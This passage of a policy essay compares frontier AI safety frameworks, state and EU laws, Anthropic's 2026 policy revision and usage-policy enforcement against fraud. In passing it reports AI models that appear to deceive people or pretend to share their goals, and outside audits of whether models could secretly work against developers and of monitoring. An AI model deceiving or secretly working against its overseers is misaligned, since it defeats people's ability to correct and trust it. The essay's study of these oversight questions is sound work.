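Agreement on particular dangers grew more slowly. In November 2024, the Frontier Model Forum said every framework should cover two domains: cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It said there was no broad consensus on others, such as autonomous systems. Seven months later, it wrote that a consensus was emerging on autonomous behaviour, but it could report only that each member's framework covered at least two of the three domains.

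### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, in September 2025. The act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarizes these as autonomous crime, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), contrasts these dangers with "more immediate risks such as bias,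 misinformation, or privacy concerns".

The law applies to few companies. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and a "large" developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents.

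California sets a much lower threshold for a catastrophe than the developers do. An earlier version of the bill set it at more than 100 casualties, which legislators later cut to 50. Britain's risk register uses 1,000. Legislators were evidently able to write a short list of dangers into law without adopting a threshold as high as OpenAI's.

The single-incident requirement does more to exclude everyday harms. The scam gang in the earlier example stole three times the law's dollar figure, but in 1.5 million separate thefts, so the definition probably wouldn't cover it.

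New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) described SB 53 as mirroring the bill that New York's legislature had approved, and amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated made the two laws more alike. Two of the largest states have therefore written a version of the developers' focus on catastrophic risks into law, which is good evidence that officials find it usable.

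### The European code and fundamental rights

The European Union's AI Act started from a wider definition, under which the "systemic risk" of a general-purpose model can come from effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety chapter lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's compliance document uses the same four headings.

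Developers who follow the code must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have much more discretion over those risks. Early drafts required every developer to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. When the drafters dropped this requirement, civil society groups objected that the Act protects fundamental rights, and that a code for applying it should not leave the assessment of risks to those rights to the developer. Developers argued more broadly that the drafts went beyond what the Act required.

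The Frontier Model Forum's point about culture is the closest thing to a principled defence of the shorter list, though the Forum was not writing about this dispute. The defence is weak in the European Union, where discrimination is illegal in every member state. A better defence is that the effect of a model's bias depends on how an employer uses the model. A developer could still test for bias before release, for example by giving the model pairs of identical job applications under different names and comparing its ratings. The results would not show how many people would lose a job, but they would be at least as closely related to the eventual harm as the results of many tests of biological knowledge.

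Civil society groups wanted developers to assess discrimination, which is a much smaller demand than asking them to set a threshold at which they must stop a release. A company that doubts it could set such a threshold can still test for discrimination and publish the result.

### Influence in both directions

Anthropic claims some credit for these texts. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. It also said that the principles behind such frameworks had helped inform early AI policy, and named SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code as examples of governments starting to require frameworks.

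The timing fits Anthropic's influence on OpenAI, whose framework followed within three months, better than its influence on Google DeepMind, whose framework took eight. Other influences included METR, which had proposed the idea, and the UK government, which asked developers for their policies on responsible capability scaling before the 2023 summit. DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection AI all published documents in response, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. The government's request may explain the spread of these policies just as well as Anthropic's example does.

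Companies also worked on the wording of bills. Anthropic told Newsom that SB 1047 had ended up about halfway between the original bill and the version Anthropic had suggested. It endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, and wrote after the signing that the law formalized practices "that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". Amodei says the company helped pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, a similar Illinois law.

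The laws then began to shape what companies wrote. OpenAI's compliance document adopts California's figures. In its June 2026 proposal for federal legislation, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. But version 3.4 of its own policy, published a month later, still uses the phrase in its plain meaning.

| Text | Which developers | Which dangers | How large a harm |
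|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Sixteen signatories | "Severe risks" | No figure |
| Anthropic's transparency proposal (July 2025) | For example, those with about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms; misaligned autonomy | No figure |
| SB 53 (September 2025) | Models above 10²⁶ operations; "large" developers have over $500 million in revenue | Help with weapons; autonomous crime; loss of control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
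| European code, safety chapter | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; others that the developer identifies | No figure |
| Anthropic's legislative proposal (June 2026) | Models above 10²⁵ operations, if the developer has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Biological weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; automated research | In line with SB 53 |

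The 2026 proposal makes the lack of a cyberattack threshold in Anthropic's own framework look stranger. Anthropic wants the law to require every large developer to test for offensive cyber operations, which it counts among the risks that are severe, difficult to reverse and plausible in the near term. This doesn't quite conflict with its framework, because the proposed law would mainly require testing and reporting. But Anthropic can't explain the missing threshold by saying that other developers or legislators would reject one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have such a threshold, and Anthropic is itself asking legislators to cover the risk.

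In the same month, Amodei gave a further reason for a short list. He argued that government should be able to block the release of a dangerous model, and that this power "must be scoped to" the four risks, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. This is a strong argument about law, because an official who could ban a model for harming society could use that power against a company whose politics the government disliked. A power to ban only models that help make biological weapons would leave less room for abuse. The argument does not apply to a voluntary framework, in which a company restrains only itself.

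Putting the list into law also conflicts with the aim of being iterative. Amodei warns that if a company gives itself a fixed list of requirements, it may spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on those that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest dangers may not be on the list. He says Anthropic has seen this happen several times with its own policy. The company can revise its policy in weeks, but changing a statute is much harder. Anthropic tries to address this by saying that the covered risks may need to change over time and by giving a government agency a role in keeping the guidance current.

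### Agreement and importance

One objection is that the dangers that are easiest to agree on aren't necessarily the most important. Companies from rival countries can all oppose bioterrorism, partly because none of them makes money from it. They have more to lose from rules on job losses, surveillance or addictive products. If developers choose which harms to cover by how easily everyone can agree on them, they will tend to leave out the ones their own businesses cause.

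Defenders of a narrow rule can reply that it does more good than a broad one that never passes. Suppose a broad bill would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and has a 20 percent chance of passing, while a narrow bill would prevent 300 of those deaths and has a 90 percent chance. The broad bill would then save an expected 200 lives a year, and the narrow one 270. If legislators who pass the narrow bill have a 20 percent chance of adding the rest later, its expected benefit rises to 396. But if the narrow law satisfies them and they never add the rest, its expected benefit stays at 270, and the broad bill would be the better choice if its chance of passing were above 27 percent.

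The reply therefore depends on whether a narrow rule makes a broader one less likely. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that frameworks should concentrate on catastrophic risks, as one tool among many, but warns that they might "reduce the urgency for government intervention" by making developers look careful. It also thinks unilateral commitments deal poorly with dangers that arise from many AI systems at once. It compares these dangers to climate change, where no single company's emissions raise the sea level.

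A federal law could block broader rules more directly, by overriding state laws. Anthropic noted in 2024 that federal regulation could do this. In its more protective 2026 proposal, Anthropic says Congress should override state law only if it enacts a rigorous regime, and only on the functions that the federal law covers. Under that rule, a state could still pass laws on biased hiring. A federal law that covered only catastrophic risk but overrode every state law on AI would leave people with less protection against other harms than they have now.

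The history of these bills also gives less support to a short list than it seems. SB 1047 covered only catastrophic harm, and it failed. Anthropic said the bill had not won over "a critical mass of stakeholders". SB 53 covers similar dangers but requires less, mainly that developers publish plans and report incidents, so lighter duties probably helped it pass more than a narrower scope did. And the European Union did pass a broad law, the AI Act, which regulates AI in hiring as well as general-purpose models.

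A short list of risks also hasn't produced agreement about when to act. Anthropic had hoped that once a model crossed one of its thresholds, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to require safeguards too. By February 2026, it had concluded that this mostly hadn't happened. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Experts couldn't tell whether a given model had reached the threshold, even though the danger of a model helping to make biological weapons was easy to understand.

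Developers can also make a framework easy for others to adopt without shortening the list of harms they address themselves. Since version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic has separated the measures it will take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry. It could divide harms in the same way, recommending a short list to legislators and rivals while also testing its own models for fraud and discrimination. Rivals that copied only the short list would still do at least as much as they do today.

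## Keeping the framework from growing to cover everything

Anthropic prefers to keep its safety framework small, though a company that tests its models for fraud and discrimination could include those tests in its framework. Anthropic says the policy "is not designed to be comprehensive" and that the company wants to keep it focused "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". When a law requires something more or different, Anthropic covers it in a separate document.

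Anthropic uses "obligation" mainly to mean legal duties. It doesn't say in this passage whether it should add lesser harms voluntarily, but a framework could grow just as easily in response to campaigns and news stories as to new laws.

Anthropic takes the same approach in the footnote that gives "catastrophic risk" its plain meaning instead of a statutory one. Otherwise legislators would partly control what the policy covers. California's lawmakers halved the casualty figure in SB 53 while they were writing it, and a policy tied to their definition would have had to change too. Outsiders can't easily check whether an event fits a plain meaning, though. An attack that killed 5,000 people would far exceed California's figure, but careful readers could disagree about whether it amounted to a "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

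### If-then commitments

The case for a small framework depends on the kind of promise companies originally put in it, called an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay deployment or development if the safeguards aren't ready.

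Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If the advice would give that person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet these conditions should not even keep the model.

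Part of the appeal of an if-then promise is that people can accept it even if they disagree about when a capability will arrive. Those who expect the capability soon think the promise will lead to strong safeguards, while those who think it is decades away expect to pay for little more than some testing. This compromise wouldn't work for fraud. Criminals can already use AI models to write scam messages, so the condition is already met, and a sceptic would be agreeing to pay for safeguards now.

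Karnofsky writes that if-then commitments are "not a good fit for all risks". They suit dangers that a developer can and should prevent in advance. Risks that build up over many smaller incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and he thinks the best approach may be to notice them and react. This resembles OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, although Karnofsky's point is about which policy tool suits which risk. He also warns that the most important risks may not be the ones now getting attention.

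Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five conditions for choosing the capabilities that trigger a commitment, which he calls tripwires:

1. The capability is connected to a plausible threat.
2. Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards.
3. Without those safeguards, the potential damage is very high.
4. The description of the capability is specific enough to guide the design of the hardest practical tests.
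5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The second condition excludes some harms regardless of how bad they are. If a developer can remove a risk quickly and cheaply, it should do so as soon as the risk looks even somewhat plausible, and it doesn't need a complicated conditional promise.

For the third condition, Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. In principle, he says, the safeguards should prevent more damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful products. Fraud, for example, might fail this condition, he says, because banks would respond to the first incidents by improving their detection, perhaps with the same AI.

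He also left out some capabilities because another tripwire would give early warning of them. The tripwire for automated AI research, for example, would give warning of automated research in many other fields. He ended up with six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyberattacks, one for AI research and one for persuasion. He found the damage from persuasion difficult to quantify but thought it could plausibly be large enough to include. A developer who wants a short list can still include persuasion, so wanting a short list doesn't explain which harms the developer leaves out.

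### The cost of each added risk

For each risk a developer adds to its framework, it has to write a threat model, build tests, set a threshold, prepare safeguards and get senior managers to review the results. It then has to repeat much of this work as its models improve.

Anthropic found this hard even with a short list. Its first policy required a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, saying the old schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods. Anthropic's published review of the policy's first year found that the company had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

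Testing has since become harder. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to be very informative about its newest models. The company therefore relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. A company that struggles to keep its tests informative in one of four areas would have more trouble if its framework covered twenty.

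A promise that can stop a release is also easier to keep if it rarely applies. Suppose a company releases six models a year, and each risk in its framework has an independent 2 percent chance of delaying a given release by mistake. With four risks, each release has about an 8 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁴) of a mistaken delay, or roughly one such delay every two years. With twenty risks, the chance rises to about 33 percent, or about two mistaken delays a year. Managers who kept losing sales to false alarms would soon look for ways around the rule, and they might then ignore a real warning about bioweapons.

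This is a good argument for limiting how many risks can stop a release, but a weaker one for limiting how many a framework covers. The company in this example could let four risks stop a release and only publish its test results for the other sixteen. That would still take work, but it would cause no extra delays.

### Separate documents for legal duties

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail its plan for complying with the law. According to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the document shows how the company meets the requirements of SB 53 and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy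 remains voluntary and sets out what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

Anthropic's voluntary policy covers a narrower list of risks than the legal minimum. The compliance framework includes cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats, but none of the four thresholds in the voluntary policy is for any of these. Anthropic already assesses cyberattacks for its compliance framework, so leaving them out of the voluntary policy's thresholds can't save it much testing. Mainly, the company avoids another set of commitments about what to do when a model becomes dangerous enough.

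OpenAI similarly separates its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, from its Preparedness Framework, in which it may go further than the law requires. The compliance document covers models that the law defines partly by training compute, while the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on those legal thresholds. The compliance document also sets a lower threshold for harm and includes harmful manipulation.

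Like the Preparedness Framework, the compliance document can stop a release. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless it adds further protections. OpenAI doesn't say that either document overrides the other, so a covered model presumably has to satisfy both. The same Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations under each, and the compliance document cites an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment. A risk of manipulation could therefore, in principle, stop a release even though OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion in its voluntary framework.

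Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide on releases under the voluntary policy. When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it didn't say which document would prevail if the two conflicted. A release that broke a legal duty would be unlawful even if the voluntary policy allowed it.

The compliance documents are also legally enforceable, unlike the voluntary ones. In endorsing SB 53, Anthropic wrote that developers would have to be "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties". But the state may struggle to detect violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, points out that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

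Penalties also give a company a reason to promise less, or more vaguely. OpenAI decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable. It can also revise its compliance document, under the oversight of its legal staff, as long as it publishes material changes within 30 days. Keeping the voluntary policy separate could encourage a company to make more ambitious promises there, since breaking them would be embarrassing but wouldn't lead to a fine. But Anthropic weakened its voluntary promises two months after publishing its compliance framework.

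### Anthropic's change of commitments in February 2026

Anthropic previously described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that this commitment always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same thresholds without equivalent protections.

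Version 3.0 changed the starting point:

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't put the matching safeguards in place | It pauses development and deployment, unless the exception applies | It reports the gap and explains its decision; it must delay only in certain situations |
| Competitors have weaker safeguards | It may lower its own, and would make the case for regulation to the U.S. government | It has not promised the stronger safeguards in the first place |
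| A state might steal a highly capable model | It promises stronger security for later capability levels | It recommends stronger security to the whole industry |
| A competitor has a better safeguard at a similar cost | No comparable promise | It makes a significant effort to match it |

Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could leave careless competitors in front. It also cited ambiguous test results, a political climate that had turned against regulation, and later safeguards that a single company might find impossible to implement. It pointed to a report in which the research organization RAND said that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have kept its promise by setting easy requirements for the later safeguards, but it said this would have undermined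 the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic says the earlier promise led it to build better filters for dangerous questions and answers about weapons, and to activate its third level of protections, called ASL-3, in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. But as Williams and Freund explain, the promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

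Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, recommendations for the industry and a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of the old promise. The roadmap lists goals against which the company publicly grades itself, though Anthropic says they are "not hard commitments". By April 2026 it had met two of them, by launching ambitious research projects on security and completing an internal report on its data retention policies. Launching a research project is much easier than achieving the security it aims for, but Anthropic then replaced the research goal with more detailed ones.

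Some of Anthropic's commitments are still binding. It will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what its competitors do. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models pose similar dangers, it needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The policy also requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that have reached its threshold for automated research. One is when Anthropic is clearly in the lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic hasn't matched their protections.

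After readers asked whether Anthropic could still pause in other circumstances, it clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to do so, as every company is. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the policy doesn't require it, which is reassuring about its intentions but doesn't commit it to pausing.

### What critics say about the change

Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many of its commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, said that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* also quotes him as calling the change further evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risk.

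Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause unilaterally, and said Anthropic was responsible for that.

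In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critic argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time, and that Anthropic should have presented the policy as an internal document published for transparency. Another commenter said people had expected adjustments to the safeguards, not the removal of the if-then structure, and that some had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. He also said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and had always expected if-then commitments to work mainly by leading to regulation.

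His 2024 paper supports him on the last point, because in it he suggested escape clauses and warned that voluntary commitments alone would probably not keep risks low. But his own expectations don't establish what Anthropic's employees told other people. The critic's argument about revisable promises is also slightly too broad, because it would apply to every voluntary framework. A public promise can still influence a company if breaking it would harm the company. Williams and Freund argue that the old pause commitment worked this way, because it increased the damage to Anthropic's reputation if it deployed a model without adequate protections. They doubt that Anthropic would face the same reaction if it admitted to an unacceptable risk in a Risk Report.

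Even so, Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also valued the new reports, particularly because these cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Their remaining, more practical criticism is that Anthropic could have made promises that don't depend on what its competitors do, such as minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying any model above a certain level.

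*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* criticises more broadly how the industry treats warning signs. It describes commitments that people might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI systems appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. It argues that companies should pause because models have now done these things, or nearly done them. Nobody made those particular commitments, so no company has broken them. But the example shows why a written threshold is useful, since people can get used to behaviour that would have alarmed them a few years earlier.

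### A narrow scope with fewer binding promises

Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause even though its framework covered few risks. Before February 2026, its formal thresholds concerned only weapons and automated AI research. The difficulty was how much the company would have to do about each harm, how uncertain the tests were and what its competitors might do. Anthropic did not cite the number of harms covered as a reason for giving it up, though a longer list might have made the promise fail sooner.

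Williams and Freund note that in the same revision Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from its list, and added sabotage by AI systems. Anthropic didn't explain the removals, and Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The removals are hard to explain as a way to protect Anthropic's promise to pause, because the company was dropping that promise at the same time.

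The argument about workload still applies to Anthropic. A Risk Report on fraud would need threat models and evidence, and the people who wrote it would have less time to assess bioweapons risks. But the argument about false alarms is now much weaker, because a finding in a Risk Report doesn't usually oblige Anthropic to delay anything. If Anthropic concluded that a model significantly increased fraud, it could publish that conclusion, describe its safeguards and release the model anyway, as it is now allowed to do with many more serious risks.

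Anthropic's one better reply is its hope that independent bodies or governments will eventually hold all the leading developers to its industry recommendations. Those recommendations could then stop releases, so keeping the number of recommendations small would matter again.

The argument for a narrow scope currently fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, although Anthropic states it more explicitly. The Preparedness Framework can still stop a release, so each Tracked Category OpenAI adds could delay a product. OpenAI may relax its requirements in response to a less careful competitor, but they apply until it does.

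## Leaving other harms to usage policies and trust and safety teams

A company can more easily defend leaving fraud out of its framework if other people at the company handle it. Anthropic says in version 3.4 of its framework that catastrophic risks are "not the only risks we consider important", and that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns. When Anthropic announced the framework's second version in October 2024, it said the Usage Policy forbids, for example, spreading misinformation, inciting violence or hateful behaviour, and fraud.

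Before OpenAI published the first version of its framework, it said in a statement for the 2023 AI Safety Summit that the framework would "complement and extend" existing safety work, including that of its Safety Systems team. OpenAI still presents the framework as an addition to this wider work, which it now calls its "safety stack". Google DeepMind similarly presents its own framework as an addition to Google's other safety practices.

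A developer can argue that fraud should be left to usage policies and trust and safety teams without claiming that fraud is unimportant or hard to measure. But the argument works only if those policies and teams protect people reasonably well.

### Rules for customers and rules for models

OpenAI addresses everyday harms in its usage policies. *Usage policies* (2026) sets rules for customers. OpenAI calls these rules one part of a "broader safety ecosystem" and warns that people who break them may lose access to its systems. In the previous version, *Usage policies* (2025), OpenAI prohibited threats, intimidation, harassment and defamation, and said it would correct enforcement mistakes.

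The other document, the Model Spec, describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), OpenAI reorganized it around five values: loyalty to what people intend, avoiding harm, honesty, respect for people's autonomy, and care.

A rule for customers may not change the model itself. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI clarified that its tools are not a substitute for professional medical or legal advice. The law firm Baker Donelson wrote in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that the tools would continue to operate in the same manner. The change made users more clearly responsible for relying on a chatbot's legal advice without improving the advice.

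The Model Spec can cover harms in which nobody breaks a rule. Suppose a chatbot encourages a man to put his savings into a bad business because he seems to want encouragement. He hasn't misused the product, so OpenAI has no reason to ban him. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the Spec allows users to ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one merely because it thinks they would like to hear it. OpenAI also wants models to help people make their own decisions. The company no longer tracks persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, so the Spec is one of the places where it still addresses models that might manipulate their users.

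However, the Spec is a goal, and CNA reported that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect it and that the company is exploring new training methods to help them learn its principles. Anthropic publishes a similar document for Claude, which it calls a constitution.

### How Anthropic deals with fraud

Fraud is a useful example because Anthropic names it in its rules and in its account of how it tests models. Anthropic (2026) describes most of the process on its Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices.

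Anthropic's rules prohibit fraud, and before releasing a model, the company has staff and outside experts try to make it break those rules, for example by helping with a scam. The teams that train the model and build its safeguards use the results to decide what to change. For child safety, experts at Thorn, an organization that works against child sexual abuse, described signs often seen in grooming, and Anthropic says it used their feedback to update its rules, automated detection and models.

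Once the model is in use, the company runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to find possible violations. If fraud is rare, a flag alone isn't enough to show that a user attempted it. Suppose 1,000 of every million conversations involve attempted fraud, and a classifier catches 90 percent of these while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It flags 900 real attempts and 9,990 innocent conversations, so only about one flag in twelve is correct, and a company that banned every flagged account would mostly ban innocent people.

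People need to review some cases. Anthropic says it combines classifiers with human review to deal with election abuse, including election fraud. It also has a Threat Intelligence team that investigates more sophisticated misuse, partly by comparing patterns of use with data from outside the company. Such investigations matter for organized scams because a gang can spread its work over hundreds of accounts that each look fairly ordinary.

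If Anthropic confirms a violation, it can restrict or remove the account. It can also steer the model's answers away from harm during a conversation. A ban achieves more the sooner it comes and the harder it is for the user to return. The hypothetical scam gang in the earlier example took $10 million a day, or $3 billion in a 300-day year. If the developer closed each of the gang's accounts after one day, and the gang needed four days to open another, it would operate one day in five and still take $600 million a year. If the developer closed each account after a tenth of a day, the gang would take about $73 million.

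The last step is public reporting. Anthropic regularly updates a page called System Trust and Reporting. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. Such reports can't fully show whether the system works, because a company can count the accounts it closes but usually can't know how many people lost money in scams it missed.

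### How Anthropic weighs harms outside its framework

Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (April 2025) explains how the company chooses its response to different harms. The company considers physical, psychological and economic effects, effects on society, and effects on people's freedom to make their own decisions. For each, it looks at seven factors: likelihood, scale, who is affected, duration, causality, how much the technology contributes, and whether anyone can feasibly reduce the harm.

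Several of these factors resemble OpenAI's criteria for a Tracked Category. Causality corresponds roughly to "plausible", scale to "severe", the technology's contribution to "net new", and the feasibility of reducing the harm to "irremediable". But OpenAI tracks only harms that meet all of its criteria. Anthropic uses its factors to decide how strongly to respond, so it can still provide some protection against a harm that scores low on one of them. Anthropic's factors include likelihood, which OpenAI's definition of severe harm leaves out. They don't include measurability, so Anthropic doesn't have to wait for a good test before acting.

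Anthropic used this approach when it developed computer use, which lets a model operate software on a screen. It considered whether people could use the feature for fraud on banking websites, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) or influence campaigns. It then set stricter thresholds for enforcement and adopted a monitoring method called hierarchical summarization, in which an AI system summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes the summaries. This lets reviewers notice suspicious patterns without reading every private conversation.

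The approach also accounts for the drawbacks of refusing too much. Anthropic evaluated how Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded to ambiguous requests and reduced unnecessary refusals by 45 percent, while keeping what it called strong safeguards against truly harmful content. This is an advantage over a simple prohibition, because someone who wants to recognize a scam may ask much the same questions as someone who wants to run one, and a model that refuses both does little to protect potential victims.

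Developers publish some results in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic says its cards include the results of safety evaluations and of attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour, and that its model documentation covers tests for child safety. The company also studies discrimination, elections and political even-handedness, and has published its even-handedness test for others to use. It works with outside groups to check how its models handle extremist material. A developer can thus test for many harms before a release even if its framework doesn't cover them. The main difference from harms the framework does cover is what the developer has promised to do about a bad result.

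### Comparing the two systems

| Question | Frontier safety framework | Usage policy and trust and safety team |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | Evidence that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability | A request, account or pattern of use that breaks the rules |
| Can it stop a release? | OpenAI: yes, until safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic: it must delay only in certain situations | Anthropic tests models before release but names no result on fraud that would stop one |
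| Who decides? | OpenAI: top management, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Mainly the staff who enforce the rules |
| What does the company publish? | Anthropic: a Risk Report every three to six months | The rules and some test results; OpenAI plans a Community Safety Report every six months |
| Do outsiders check it? | Reviewers comment on Anthropic's Risk Reports; four organizations are assessing OpenAI's models and safeguards | Anthropic hires experts to test its models against its rules |

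Usage policies and trust and safety teams constrain customers much more than they constrain the developer. Anthropic can close an account within moments of detecting abuse, and it reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. But a usage policy mostly lists what customers promise not to do, while a frontier safety framework lists what the developer says it will do. If a gang uses Claude to rob pensioners, only the gang has broken the Usage Policy. Critics can therefore fairly say that the system for everyday harms is weaker than the one for catastrophic risks.

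Anthropic's three main channels for employees to raise concerns reflect this difference. One is for emergencies involving harmful use, another is a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and the third is an anonymous channel specifically for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee who thought managers were ignoring fraud could use the general forum, with some protection for confidentiality, but Anthropic doesn't describe an anonymous channel for that complaint.

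Outside checks also focus on the gravest risks. ITPro reported that OpenAI has agreed to give "deep access" to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. None of this work covers how well OpenAI catches scammers or protects people from harassment.

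The two systems share some tools. Anthropic expects that a developer whose model could help make weapons will probably need either to restrict the model's behaviour or to quickly detect and act on usage policy violations. For a model that could automate research, it thinks the developer will probably need an internal usage policy that even the chief executive would find hard to get round. OpenAI has also relied more on monitoring since the Hugging Face incident, and by November 2026 it was monitoring its frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company.

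Companies have a reason to maintain their systems for handling everyday misuse, because those systems also help prevent catastrophes. If Anthropic neglected its detection tools, its protection against weapons would probably suffer. But a company could still assign its best investigators to weapons and leave fraud to a classifier, and its framework would give it no reason to do otherwise.

### Harms that one developer cannot fix

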